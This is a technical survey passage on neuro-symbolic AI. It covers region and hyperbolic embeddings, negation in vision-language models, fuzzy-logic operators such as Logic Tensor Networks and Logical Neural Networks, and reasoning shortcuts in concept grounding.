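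Convex regions cannot always separate mutually exclusive relations, however many dimensions the space has. Suppose a knife and a toy are next to each other, each is identical to itself, and nothing is next to itself. If the knife is at 0 and the toy is at 1, the pairs for "next to" are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the pairs for "identical to" are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both convex regions must contain the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), so they overlap even though the relations are exclusive. The same happens wherever the knife and toy are placed. Bourgaux and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that a consistent knowledge base can lack a convex model.

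Of the nine methods that Bourgaux and colleagues examined, only two could represent every consistent knowledge base in their chosen language, and neither had an implementation. ELEm, one of the seven implemented methods, represents concepts and objects as balls and relations as fixed shifts. If a child holds a knife and a toy, shifting the child's ball by the vector for "holds" must put it inside both the knife's ball and the toy's. But the knife is in Sharp, the toy is in Blunt, and those regions don't overlap, so the child's ball must be empty. An empty set lies inside every region, so in this model the child is both sharp and blunt.

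However, a model that is strongly faithful about individual objects can never predict a new fact, such as that the toy is probably within reach. Bourgaux and colleagues recommend strong faithfulness for general statements and weak faithfulness for facts about individuals.

### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Researchers usually test these models by hiding some true statements, changing one part of each at random, and checking whether the model ranks the true ones above the altered ones. This treats every altered statement as false, but logic distinguishes three cases. If the kitchen definition holds and the stove is hot, "the stove is dangerous" is entailed, "the stove is not dangerous" is contradictory, and "the stove is sharp" is undetermined. Useful predictions come from the undetermined statements, but the usual training and testing treat them the same as contradictory ones.

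Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, set four increasingly strict requirements for a model's scores. The weakest is that entailed statements score above contradictory ones. The second is that every contradictory statement scores below every statement that could be true. The third is that undetermined statements, which the ontology neither entails nor contradicts, score strictly between the other two groups. The strictest also ranks undetermined statements by the share of the ontology's models (the interpretations that satisfy it) in which they hold. For example, Dangerous is true in five of the eight interpretations that satisfy the kitchen definition and Hot in four, so with no further information Dangerous should score higher.

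They tested seven models on a small ontology about pizza, using statements of the form "every C is a D". Mean reciprocal rank, the usual accuracy measure, is 1 if the true statement always ranks first. Guessing would give about 50% in the last two columns.

| Model | Mean reciprocal rank | Entailed scores above contradictory | Contradictory scores at least as high as undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
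| TransE (points and shifts) | 0.20 | 61% | 61% |
| Box²EL (boxes) | 0.17 | 74% | 60% |
| EmEL++ (balls) | 0.15 | 73% | 49% |
| ELEm (balls) | 0.14 | 70% | 48% |
| BoxE (boxes) | 0.10 | 42% | 73% |
| ComplEx (vector products) | 0.08 | 53% | 45% |
| DistMult (vector products) | 0.05 | 52% | 47% |

TransE ranks true statements best, but more than half the time it scores an impossible statement at least as high as a possible one. A good benchmark result therefore shows that a model has learned which statements resemble the known ones, but gives little evidence that its scores are consistent with the ontology. The three models designed for ontologies separated entailed from contradictory statements better than the others, so their geometry seems to help with this weakest requirement.

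Results also depended on the kind of statement. All models were weak on simple containment, but results on disjointness were good. On statements of the form "everything that is C and D is E", the two ball models ranked entailed and contradictory statements in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. Mashkova and Hoehndorf trace this to the released code, which leaves out a term for the size of E's ball, so the result isn't good evidence against representing concepts as balls.

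Training can reduce the problem. When Mashkova and Hoehndorf used only contradictions as wrong examples, instead of random alterations, the three-way order improved in all 12 combinations of model and statement type, by up to 13 percentage points. But in most combinations, more than 43% of the tested triples were still out of order, and ranking accuracy worsened in half of the 12.

### Hyperbolic spaces for images and text

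Hyperbolic image-text embeddings apply a similar idea of containment to dual encoders and, unlike the models described so far, represent photographs. In hyperbolic space, the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 in a flat plane and about 69,000 in a standard hyperbolic one. This suits hierarchies, because the number of terms also tends to multiply at each more specific level.

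In 2023, Karan Desai and colleagues introduced MERU, a counterpart of CLIP that represents images and text in hyperbolic space. Each text has a cone that opens away from the centre of the space, and texts closer to the centre have wider cones. Training combines the usual contrastive objective with a penalty for images that lie outside their caption's cone. "Knife" should therefore end up near the centre with a wide cone, and pictures of particular knives farther out.

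MERU did about as well at classification and retrieval as a CLIP model trained on the same data, with only modest gains in accuracy. The clearer difference was that moving from an image's vector towards the centre of MERU's space led through a longer series of increasingly general captions. But the penalty encourages containment but doesn't guarantee it, and it applies to pairs of captions and images, not directly to pairs of concepts. The space also has no operation for "not", because the region outside a cone is not itself a cone.

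### How dual encoders handle "not"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In one task, a model searches for images that match a description such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it chooses among four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny.

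On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption only affirmed something, but 3% of the time when it only denied something. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP does worse than chance on denials because the word "not" has little effect on its scores. If a picture shows a dog and no cat, "this image does not include a cat" is correct, but CLIP gives a higher score to "this image does not include a dog" because it mentions a dog. Models up to seven times larger did no better. The accuracy of two medical models fell by 16 and 33 percentage points when a question about X-rays involved negation.

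The text vectors show the same pattern. CLIP's vectors for captions that say an object is present overlap with its vectors for captions that say the object is absent. ConCLIP, a version fine-tuned on negation, separates the two groups but puts "no dog" and "no cat" in nearly the same place. An encoder trained only on text keeps both distinctions, so a single vector per caption can represent both.

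Alhamoud and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on tens of millions of synthetic captions that mention absent objects. In searches with negation, the right photograph appeared in the top five results 57.8% of the time, up from 48.0%. Fine-tuning on the original captions alone gave 54.5%, so most of the gain came from the additional training. The evidence for the synthetic captions is stronger in caption choice, where they raised accuracy from 39% to 47%, or to 54% when training also included multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on the original captions lowered accuracy to 35%.

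Models that process a picture and a question together also had trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that accuracy first fell and then rose as model size increased.

### SpaceVLM: moving away from the excluded concept

Kang and colleagues' conditions for an ideal space had already raised the problem of where to put "not a chair". Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, argue that no single vector can represent such a phrase, because it allows endlessly many unrelated pictures. Suppose a unit vector n has an inner product above some threshold β with every picture that isn't of a cat, by a margin of at least δ. Take m such pictures whose vectors are nearly at right angles. Their sum has a length of about √m, so

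m(β + δ) ≤ √m

and β + δ is at most 1/√m. As m grows, this forces β + δ down to zero or below.

That is a contradiction only if the threshold β can't be negative. Suppose cat pictures have an inner product of 0.8 with a vector c, and unrelated pictures have 0. Then their inner products with −c are −0.8 and 0, and a threshold of −0.4 separates them. More generally, the points on a sphere within a certain angle of c form a cap, and all other points form a cap around −c, so a single vector with a threshold can represent "not a cat". But it can't exactly represent a combination such as "a dog but not a cat", because the intersection of two caps usually isn't a cap.

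SpaceVLM is designed for such combinations. A language model splits the caption into two affirmative ones, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP turns them into vectors a and n. The target region lies within an angle α of a but not within α of n. SpaceVLM represents it by the direction at its middle,

d = [sin(α + θ/2) a − sin(α − θ/2) n] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between a and n. If the two captions have a similarity of 0.8 and the caps' threshold is 0.9, then d is about 1.16a − 0.21n. Its similarity is 0.99 to the dog caption and 0.72 to the cat caption. Despite the argument against single vectors, the system in the end compares each picture with one vector. It differs from CLIP in subtracting part of the excluded concept.

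This simple change had large effects. The table shows the original CLIP's percent accuracy on NegBench's caption-choice questions. "Denial only" covers questions whose correct caption makes only a negative statement.

| Test images | CLIP, all questions | With SpaceVLM | CLIP, denial only | With SpaceVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 39.2 | 66.3 | 6.6 | 71.8 |
| VOC photographs | 37.9 | 81.1 | 3.0 | 84.2 |
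| MSR-VTT videos | 31.6 | 58.0 | 15.6 | 34.0 |

On a slightly different CLIP model, SpaceVLM scored 68.1% on COCO, compared with 48.6% for Kang and colleagues' similarity map. In COCO searches with negation, SpaceVLM raised the share of queries with the right photograph in the top five from 47.9% to 55.1%, about the same as for ordinary queries. When SpaceVLM supplied the text vectors for an image generator, the share of pictures that left out the unwanted object rose from 28.5% to 60.9%.

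The method may work less well elsewhere than it did in these tests. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tuned the threshold for each dataset and fine-tuned the caption splitter on samples from COCO and VOC, which may partly explain the smaller gain on videos for captions that only deny something. The language model also finds what "not" applies to, so CLIP never has to interpret the word.

### A negation direction inside CLIP

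Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, question the usual way of scoring searches. NegBench labels one photograph as correct for each query, but many others may also show, say, a kitchen with nobody in it. A model that returns one of those gets no credit. They therefore had a multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL, check whether each result fits the rest of the query and whether the excluded object is absent.

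The table shows the percentage of NegBench queries for which the first result passed each check. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Fits the query | Fits, and excluded object absent | Share of fitting results without the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| ConCLIP | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 |
| CLIP fine-tuned by Alhamoud and colleagues | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |
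| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |

NegCLIP has by far the best total, but nearly all of its advantage comes from finding relevant pictures. Among the relevant pictures they retrieve, all four models avoid the unwanted object about equally often. Even CLIP does so 85% of the time, probably because most pictures don't contain that object anyway. Search scores on this benchmark are therefore a weak measure of how well a model handles negation.

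Sammani and colleagues then looked for negation inside CLIP's text encoder. They took 4,000 captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a linear classifier on each layer to tell the two kinds apart. By the fourth layer it was at least 99% accurate on new captions. The classifier's weights define a direction w, scaled to length 1. To steer the encoder, they replaced the caption's internal vector h at every layer with

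(1 − α)h + α‖h‖w

where α = 0.13 worked best.

On 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, steering raised the share of correct first results from 44.9% to 54.3%. The fine-tuned CLIP of Alhamoud and colleagues reached 53.1% with millions of training examples. But when two smaller versions of Qwen3-VL judged the results instead, the fine-tuned model scored higher than steering, 55.9% to 53.7% and 55.0% to 54.0%. Steering did better under all three judges when they assessed the top five results. There were only ten queries about unusual scenes, such as a book not made of paper, and steering got the first result right for eight of them, compared with six for CLIP.

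The classifier shows that CLIP encodes whether a caption contains a negation, but not that it encodes what the negation applies to. Steering adds the same direction to "a kitchen with no fridge" and "a fridge with no kitchen", so any difference between them must come from the rest of the encoder. The direction also does not behave like logical negation, because steering twice moves the vector further the same way instead of back to the original concept.

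## Logical formulas with graded truth values

Another group of systems keeps the logical formulas but makes truth a matter of degree. A network takes an object's features and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each predicate, so a lukewarm stove might be Hot to degree 0.5. The system then calculates the value of each formula from those numbers. Because the numbers aren't rounded to true or false, small changes in the network's outputs lead to small changes in the formula's value, which allows the formula to be used in training.

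### Three ways to calculate "and" and "or"

A t-norm is a function that extends "and" to degrees of truth. Its result must not depend on the order or grouping of its inputs and must never fall when an input rises, and "A and true" must have the same truth value as A. Many functions meet these conditions. If "not A" has the truth value 1 − a, where a is the truth value of A, each t-norm also determines an "or", because "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)".

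| Rule | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum (Gödel) | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |

Suppose a network gives an object 0.3 for Hot, 0.8 for Sharp and 0.7 for WithinReach. The kitchen definition, "Hot or (Sharp and WithinReach)", then has three different values:

minimum and maximum: max(0.3, min(0.8, 0.7)) = 0.70

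product: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and 0.3 + 0.56 − 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.69

Łukasiewicz: 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, and 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80

A robot that avoids everything above 0.75 would avoid this object only under the Łukasiewicz rule. The three rules agree when every input is 0 or 1, but each breaks some classical laws for values in between. In the next table, A is WithinReach, B is Sharp and C is Hot, with the same degrees as before.

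| Classical law | Minimum and maximum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or not A" is 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1 |
| "A and not A" is 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| "A and A" equals A, here 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)" | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.70 and 0.50 |

No t-norm keeps all four. If "A and A" always equals A, then for any a ≤ b

a = T(a, a) ≤ T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a

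so T(a, b) must be the minimum. "A or not A" is then the larger of a and 1 − a, which is below 1 for every degree between 0 and 1. As a result, two formulas that mean the same in classical logic can have different values here, and a designer has to decide which way of writing a rule to use.

### Logic Tensor Networks

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), by Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez, introduced the best-known system of this kind. A 2020 paper of the same name, by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, gives the full version. In the kitchen, it would work as follows.

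1. Each object is a vector, or a larger array such as the pixels of a photograph. A variable x stands for a list of such objects.
2. Each predicate is a network that takes one or more of these vectors and outputs a degree. WithinReach could take the vectors of an object and a person.
3. A t-norm and its partners combine the degrees, separately for every combination of objects.
4. "For all" and "there is" become kinds of average that lean towards the lowest or the highest degree.
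5. The system combines the degrees of all formulas into one satisfaction score, and training lowers 1 minus that score.

A labelled photograph is also a formula, such as Sharp(photo 12), so labels and rules contribute to the same loss.

The value of "for all" over n objects with degrees a₁, …, aₙ is

1 − ((1/n) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

where p sets how strict the quantifier is. For the earlier set of 999 safe objects and one dangerous one, the value of "everything here is safe" falls from 0.999 for p = 1, the plain average, to 0.97 for p = 2 and 0.50 for p = 10. As p grows further it approaches 0, the minimum. Badreddine and colleagues allow a different p for each rule, so a rule with known exceptions can have a low one.

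Satisfaction scores can differ from accuracy. If a network gives 0.6 to every sharp object and 0.4 to every blunt one, it classifies all of them correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but its labels hold only to degree 0.6.

A trained network is also just one interpretation of the rules, so a formula may be true in it without following from them. Badreddine and colleagues therefore define entailment using a level q above 0.5. The rules entail a formula if every possible setting of the network's weights that satisfies the rules to at least q also satisfies the formula to at least q. To test this, they use gradient descent to search for a counterexample, a setting that satisfies the rules but not the formula. If they find none, they assume that the formula follows, although gradient descent can miss counterexamples.

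Researchers have used the method on images, including to detect relations between objects. *Faster-LTN* (2021) trains the logical rules and an object detector end to end, so a violated rule can change the features the detector computes. Outside vision, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the method to business records such as loan applications.

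### Logical Neural Networks

*Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) builds the network out of the formulas. Every basic statement and every "and", "or" and "not" has its own neuron, which holds a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the truth degree. If L is 0 and U is 1, nothing is known. Two high bounds mean true, two low bounds mean false, and L above U means there is a contradiction.

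The neurons for "and" and "or" compute

A and B: f(β − w₁(1 − a) − w₂(1 − b))

A or B: f(1 − β + w₁a + w₂b)

where f can simply cut off values below 0 and above 1. If β and both weights are 1, this is the Łukasiewicz rule. Training can change the weights, so that one input matters more than another, and constraints on them keep the neuron's behaviour classical when its inputs are 0 or 1.

Inference alternates between an upward and a downward pass. Suppose a photograph shows a cold, sharp object but not where it is. Hot has the bounds (0, 0), Sharp (1, 1) and WithinReach (0, 1). In the upward pass, "Sharp and WithinReach" gets (0, 1) and so does Dangerous, which leaves open whether the object is dangerous. If a person then adds that it is not, Dangerous becomes (0, 0), and in the downward pass both sides of the "or" must be false. Since the object is sharp, WithinReach must be false too, and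 its bounds become (0, 0). The system has inferred that the object is out of reach, like the knife on the high shelf, without being trained to predict WithinReach from Dangerous.

If camera data separately set a lower bound of 0.7 on the claim that the object is within reach, this exceeds the upper bound of 0 by 0.7. Training adds this gap to the loss and shrinks the gap by changing weights or loosening the bounds on facts and rules. Each inference step can only tighten the bounds, and Riegel and colleagues prove that repeated passes bring them within any chosen distance of their final values in finite time.

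The method did well on symbolic data. On a benchmark with 102,707 facts about a university, it answered all 14 queries completely and without errors. It also proved all 25 theorems in a test set, but the set had been cut from 937 problems by removing those with functions or equality, which it did not support. In an example with eight people, the 2016 version of Logic Tensor Networks assigned 96% satisfaction to the rule that friends of smokers smoke, despite evidence against it. The logical network lowered the rule's lower bound to 65%, which removed the contradictions.

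None of these tests used photographs. The method's neurons take truth bounds as input, so for a photograph of a kitchen, another network would still have to compute the bounds for Sharp from the pixels, even though Zhang and Sheng classify the method as unified.

### How the choice of rule changes training

Training changes each output according to its derivative, which measures how much a small change in that output would change the loss. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compare these derivatives for many t-norms. For the object with degrees 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the derivatives of Dangerous are:

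| Rule | Hot | Sharp | WithinReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a label shows that this object is dangerous, minimum and maximum apply the whole correction to WithinReach, and a tiny change in the inputs can move all of it to another predicate. The Łukasiewicz rule corrects all three predicates equally in this example, but its "and" gives no signal when the two degrees add up to less than 1, which is half of all possible pairs. The product rule nearly always gives some signal. However, the derivative of "A and B" with respect to A is B's degree of truth, so the signal is weakest when both degrees are low and the conjunction is furthest from true.

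The way a formula is written also affects whether gradient methods reach its best value. "If a then b, otherwise c" can be written as "(a and b) or (not a and c)" or, equivalently, as "(not a or b) and (a or c)". With minimum and maximum, gradient methods always reach the best value of the first form, but they reached the best value of the second from only 88.8% of random starting points. With the Łukasiewicz rule, they reached the best value of the first form from about 83.5% of starting points.

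Quantifiers make the differences larger. The Łukasiewicz version of "for all" gives a training signal for only 1/n! of possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten objects. With the minimum, training corrects only the worst case, which is a mistake if that case is a real exception, such as a raven painted red. The product works well if training uses its logarithm, which is a sum and is equivalent to the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers use. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls this the most effective choice for "for all".

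### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

Most background knowledge has the form "if A then C". Such a rule holds when C is true, but it also holds when A is false. With the product rule its value is

1 − a + ac

For a rule "A implies C" whose premise and conclusion have degrees a and c, the derivative is a for raising C and 1 − c for lowering A. These match two inferences: if the premise is true, the conclusion should be true, and if the conclusion is false, the premise should be false. Suppose that, for a knife, "Sharp and WithinReach" has degree 0.56 and Dangerous has degree 0.2. The rule that everything sharp and within reach is dangerous pushes Dangerous up with strength 0.56 and the premise down with strength 0.8. Training may therefore satisfy the rule mainly by lowering the degree of Sharp that the network assigns to the knife.

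van Krieken and colleagues work through a similar case with a picture of two objects. The network is 90% confident that the first is a chair and 95% confident that the second is part of it. It gives the second object 0.5 for cushion and 0.1 for armrest. The rule that parts of a chair are cushions or armrests has a value of 0.61. The strongest correction raises cushion, with a derivative of 0.77, which seems right. But training also lowers the confidence that the first object is a chair, with a derivative of 0.43.

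Denying the premise is often correct. If a network detects a raven that isn't black, the object is probably not a raven, because non-black things that aren't ravens far outnumber ravens. But these cases can also dominate training. "All ravens are black" gets the same truth value from a thousand black ravens with one exception as from a thousand non-ravens with one exception, although only the first collection contains much evidence about ravens.

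Other versions of "if" have different faults. The Gödel implication never lowers the premise. With a premise at 0.1 and a conclusion at 0, it still raises the conclusion, even though these values suggest that neither holds. The Łukasiewicz implication changes both by the same amount. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) shows that every implication that amounts to "not A or C" treats lowering the premise A and raising the conclusion C symmetrically.

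Badreddine and colleagues get around this by applying a rule only to the objects that meet its condition. This can change the truth value of a graded formula, though not of a classical one. Suppose only the last two of three objects meet the condition, and the conclusions have values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.83 with the usual implication, which gives the first object a value of 1 because it fails the condition, and 0.75 with the restricted version, which leaves that object out. The restriction requires a condition already known to be true or false, so it doesn't help while the network is still learning what counts as sharp.

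Van Krieken and colleagues trained networks on partly labelled data, using logical rules to learn from the unlabelled part. Adding the rules improved on training with labels alone. The largest gains came from combining operators from different t-norms, but these combinations no longer satisfy the usual logical laws. The combinations that work best for training are therefore less reliable for judging which conclusions follow from which premises.

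### Truth degrees and probabilities

The same number can be a truth degree or a probability, and a robot should act differently depending on which it is. A stove that is hot to degree 0.5 is lukewarm and safe to touch, whereas one that is hot with probability 0.5 may burn a child.

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, describe both kinds of system with one formula. For a finite number of interpretations ω it is

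F(φ) = Σ_ω ℓ(φ, ω) b(ω)

where the logic function ℓ gives the value of the formula φ in ω, and the belief b, usually from a neural network, gives the weight of ω. With infinitely many interpretations the sum becomes an integral.

In a probabilistic system, every interpretation makes each statement either true or false. Hot, Sharp and WithinReach have eight possible interpretations, and the object is dangerous in five of them. If the three statements are independent and have probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the probability that the object is dangerous is the total weight of those five interpretations, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.69. A Logic Tensor Network puts all the weight on one interpretation, in which Hot has a truth value of 0.3, Sharp 0.8 and WithinReach 0.7. F is then the degree to which the object is dangerous, with no uncertainty about its properties.

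The product rule also gives 0.69, but only because the events are independent and each statement occurs once in the definition. For "Sharp or not Sharp" the product rule gives 0.84, while the probability is 1. No rule that uses only the probabilities of A and B can calculate the probability of "A and B" in general. If A and B both have probability 0.5, the probability of "A and B" is 0.5 when they are the same event and 0 when one is the negation of the other. Systems that calculate exact probabilities therefore have to keep track of interpretations, which can take a lot of computation.

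The gap can be large in either direction. De Smet and De Raedt use the rule that a happy researcher must have coffee or a publication. If happiness is 1 and the other two are 0.5, the rule is fully true under Łukasiewicz, because the two halves add up to 1. With independent probabilities, it would hold only 75% of the time. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, describe the choice as one between two kinds of arithmetic, since probability adds and multiplies while the simplest fuzzy logic takes maxima and minima. Taking a maximum does not accumulate evidence across objects. If each of ten objects in a kitchen is dangerous with an independent probability of 0.3, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 97%, but the maximum is still 0.3.

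Some systems combine the two ideas. NeuPSL, a neural version of probabilistic soft logic, places a probability distribution over fuzzy interpretations and calculates the expected truth degree. Riegel and colleagues also describe a variant of their network that bounds probabilities without assuming independence. For the kitchen object, it gives bounds of 0.5 to 0.7 for "Sharp and WithinReach" and 0.5 to 1 for Dangerous. The range is wide because the relationship between the three properties is unknown.

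An output between 0 and 1 need not be a probability. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events. The probability that both occur is 0.14, but an ordinary network could learn to output 0.5 instead. They also warn that penalizing a network during training for breaking a rule doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rule on new inputs.

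### Fuzzy operators on existing embeddings

Dual encoders score how well a picture matches "dog" and how well it matches "man". One could treat these similarities as truth degrees and combine them with a t-norm, without any training. Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NSFL* on text searches in 325,000 Wikipedia documents, using 1,727 queries with "and", "or" and "not". The encoder first found 1,000 candidates from the full query, and each method then reranked them. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 if all the correct results come first. LogiCoL-E5 is an encoder that other researchers fine-tuned on logical queries.

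| Method | BGE-Large | E5-base | LogiCoL-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0.0648 | 0.0690 | 0.1185 |
| Minimum and maximum | 0.0555 | 0.0594 | 0.0977 |
| Product | 0.0535 | 0.0543 | 0.1059 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.0626 | 0.0608 | 0.1107 |
| Vexler and colleagues' operators | 0.0793 | 0.0836 | 0.1414 |

All three standard rules did worse than the unmodified encoder. Similarities from contrastive training are useful for ranking but have no fixed meaning as degrees of truth. The problem is clearest with the Łukasiewicz "and", which returns 0 unless the two similarities add up to more than 1. It gave 0 to between 22% and 41% of candidates, which erased the order among them. Minimum and maximum still did worse than the unmodified encoder after the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among the candidates.

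The operators that did work also use the similarity s(AB) between an item and a phrase that mentions both concepts:

A and B: 2s(AB) − max(s(A), s(B))

A and not B: s(A) − g(s(AB) − s(A))

Here g is close to 1 for the candidates that match B best and lower for the others. The second formula subtracts the amount by which adding B to the query raises the score. For a picture of a dog and a man, one encoder gave scores of 0.35 for "dog", 0.44 for "dog and man" and 0.27 for "dog and giraffe". The score for "dog but not giraffe" was 0.26, so the word "not" made almost no difference. With g = 1, the formula gives 0.43 for a dog without a giraffe and 0.26 for a dog without a man, which is the right order.

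Vexler and colleagues also ran 600 queries on 5,000 photographs, with these results:

| Query | BLIP-Large | With operators | SigLIP | With operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| A and not B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| A and B and not C | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| A or B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Average of six query types | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

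The operators helped most with exclusion and slightly worsened results for "and" on SigLIP. Simpler vector arithmetic, which adds the vectors for "and" and removes the excluded concept's direction for "not", achieved about four fifths of the average gain on BLIP-Large. On pairs of documents that differ in a negation, the share of pairs in which BGE-Large ranked both correctly rose from 26%, about chance, to 51%.

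These operators do not form a logic, because their results can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and they cannot be nested reliably. For three concepts, applying the two-part "and" twice works worse than using a separate formula. The kitchen definition puts an "and" inside an "or", a combination that is not among the six query types, so the method has no formula for it.

### A common scale without common meanings

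In Logic Tensor Networks, features and formulas share a truth scale and a training signal. Only one number per statement passes from the features to the formula, much as in a modular system, but the error passes back and changes the features. A rule about danger can therefore influence how a network processes pictures of knives, which a one-way translator would not allow.

The rule still does not determine what its predicates mean. Every t-norm gives the same result in either order, so swapping Sharp and WithinReach in the kitchen definition does not change its value. A network that outputs 0.7 for Sharp and 0.8 for WithinReach gets the same 0.70, 0.69 or 0.80 for Dangerous as before. If it swaps the two values for every object, the definition's contribution to the loss also stays the same. Distinguishing the two predicates requires training with labels for at least one of them, or with another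 rule that treats them differently.

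## How a network can satisfy the rules and misread the symbols

Swapping Sharp and WithinReach is a reasoning shortcut: it assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but still gives correct final answers under the rules. Shortcuts are possible because most neuro-symbolic systems learn from answers alone. Someone labels each photograph "dangerous" or "safe", and the network has to learn from the rule and those labels which objects are sharp. Labelling every concept in every photograph would take far more work. Unlike in the triviality problem, where a researcher could choose the map after training, the names here are fixed in advance, but the network can still attach them to the wrong things.

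### Counting the wrong readings of a driving rule

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and must otherwise go. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) use this rule as a running example in their overview of the problem, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The neural part of the system, called a concept extractor, predicts from a camera image whether each is present, and the rule turns those predictions into a decision to stop or go. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should.

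| What is on the road | Correct answer | Predictions that give this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Red light only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Both | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, or both |

A map from true to predicted concepts picks one prediction for each row. There are 4⁴, or 256, such maps, and 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them give the right answer for every row. One is the intended map, and the other 26 are shortcuts. More pictures would not rule out any of these shortcuts, because the count already assumes that the training data include all four situations. In general, M combinations of concepts that share an answer contribute a factor of M^M to the number of maps that fit. The kitchen definition makes five combinations of Hot, Sharp and WithinReach dangerous and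 three safe, so 5⁵ × 3³ = 84,375 maps fit it.

A shortcut does no harm if the rule never changes and only the decision to stop or go matters, but it causes problems when someone reuses the concepts. An ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, so one that reads pedestrians as red lights would drive at them. The car's explanations would also be wrong, since it would report a red light as the reason for stopping when it had stopped for a pedestrian. And an engineer's proof that the car always stops when Pedestrian is true would not show that it stops for actual pedestrians.

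The number of maps that satisfy the rules falls to one, the intended map, if each concept is predicted from its own part of the picture. One network predicts Pedestrian from the road, and another predicts RedLight from the traffic light. The first network outputs p(1) when there is a pedestrian and p(0) when there isn't, and the second outputs r(1) when there is a red light and r(0) when there isn't. With no pedestrian and no red light, the car must go, so p(0) and r(0) are both 0. With only a pedestrian, the car must stop, and since r(0) is 0, p(1) must be 1. With only a red light, r(1) must be 1 for the same reason.

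This argument holds only if some pictures show each hazard without the other. If every picture labelled "stop" showed both, three maps would fit, including one that never detects pedestrians. Some rules are ambiguous even with complete data. For the rule "exactly one of the two is present", 16 of the 256 maps fit. Using a separate network for each concept reduces these to two, the intended map and one that reverses both concepts.

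### Digits that add up

Many experiments give a network images of two handwritten digits, with only their sum as a label. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network that processes both images together can report every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2, without ever learning to read the digits.

Marra and colleagues describe a more extreme case with three images, where the training data specify only that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that labels every image 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0. This works only because the third number is also an unlabelled image. If the data gave the actual total, say 7, labelling every image 0 would fail. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes a similar failure, in which a network satisfies an "if" rule by always treating its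 premise as false.

In a smaller example from Marconato and colleagues, the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A single network classifies each image separately, so it assigns each digit a fixed label from 0 to 9. Labeling 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 also gives the right totals. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 labelings fit the data.

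### The formal account and its four causes

In the overview's notation, a concept extractor f turns an input x into probabilities for each combination of concepts, and an inference layer β turns those into probabilities for each answer. Let g be the true concepts. The remapping distribution α describes what the network reports, on average, when the true concepts are g:

α(g) = average of f(x) over all inputs x whose true concepts are g

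The intended α reports g itself. Any other α is a reasoning shortcut if β(α(g)) is the correct answer for every g in the training data. Some shortcuts are deterministic, meaning that they always report the same concepts for the same g. Their number is

(number of deterministic maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data) − 1

a formula that Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) proved in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Probabilistic and graded systems with the same rule have the same deterministic shortcuts, since they agree whenever every concept is definitely true or false.

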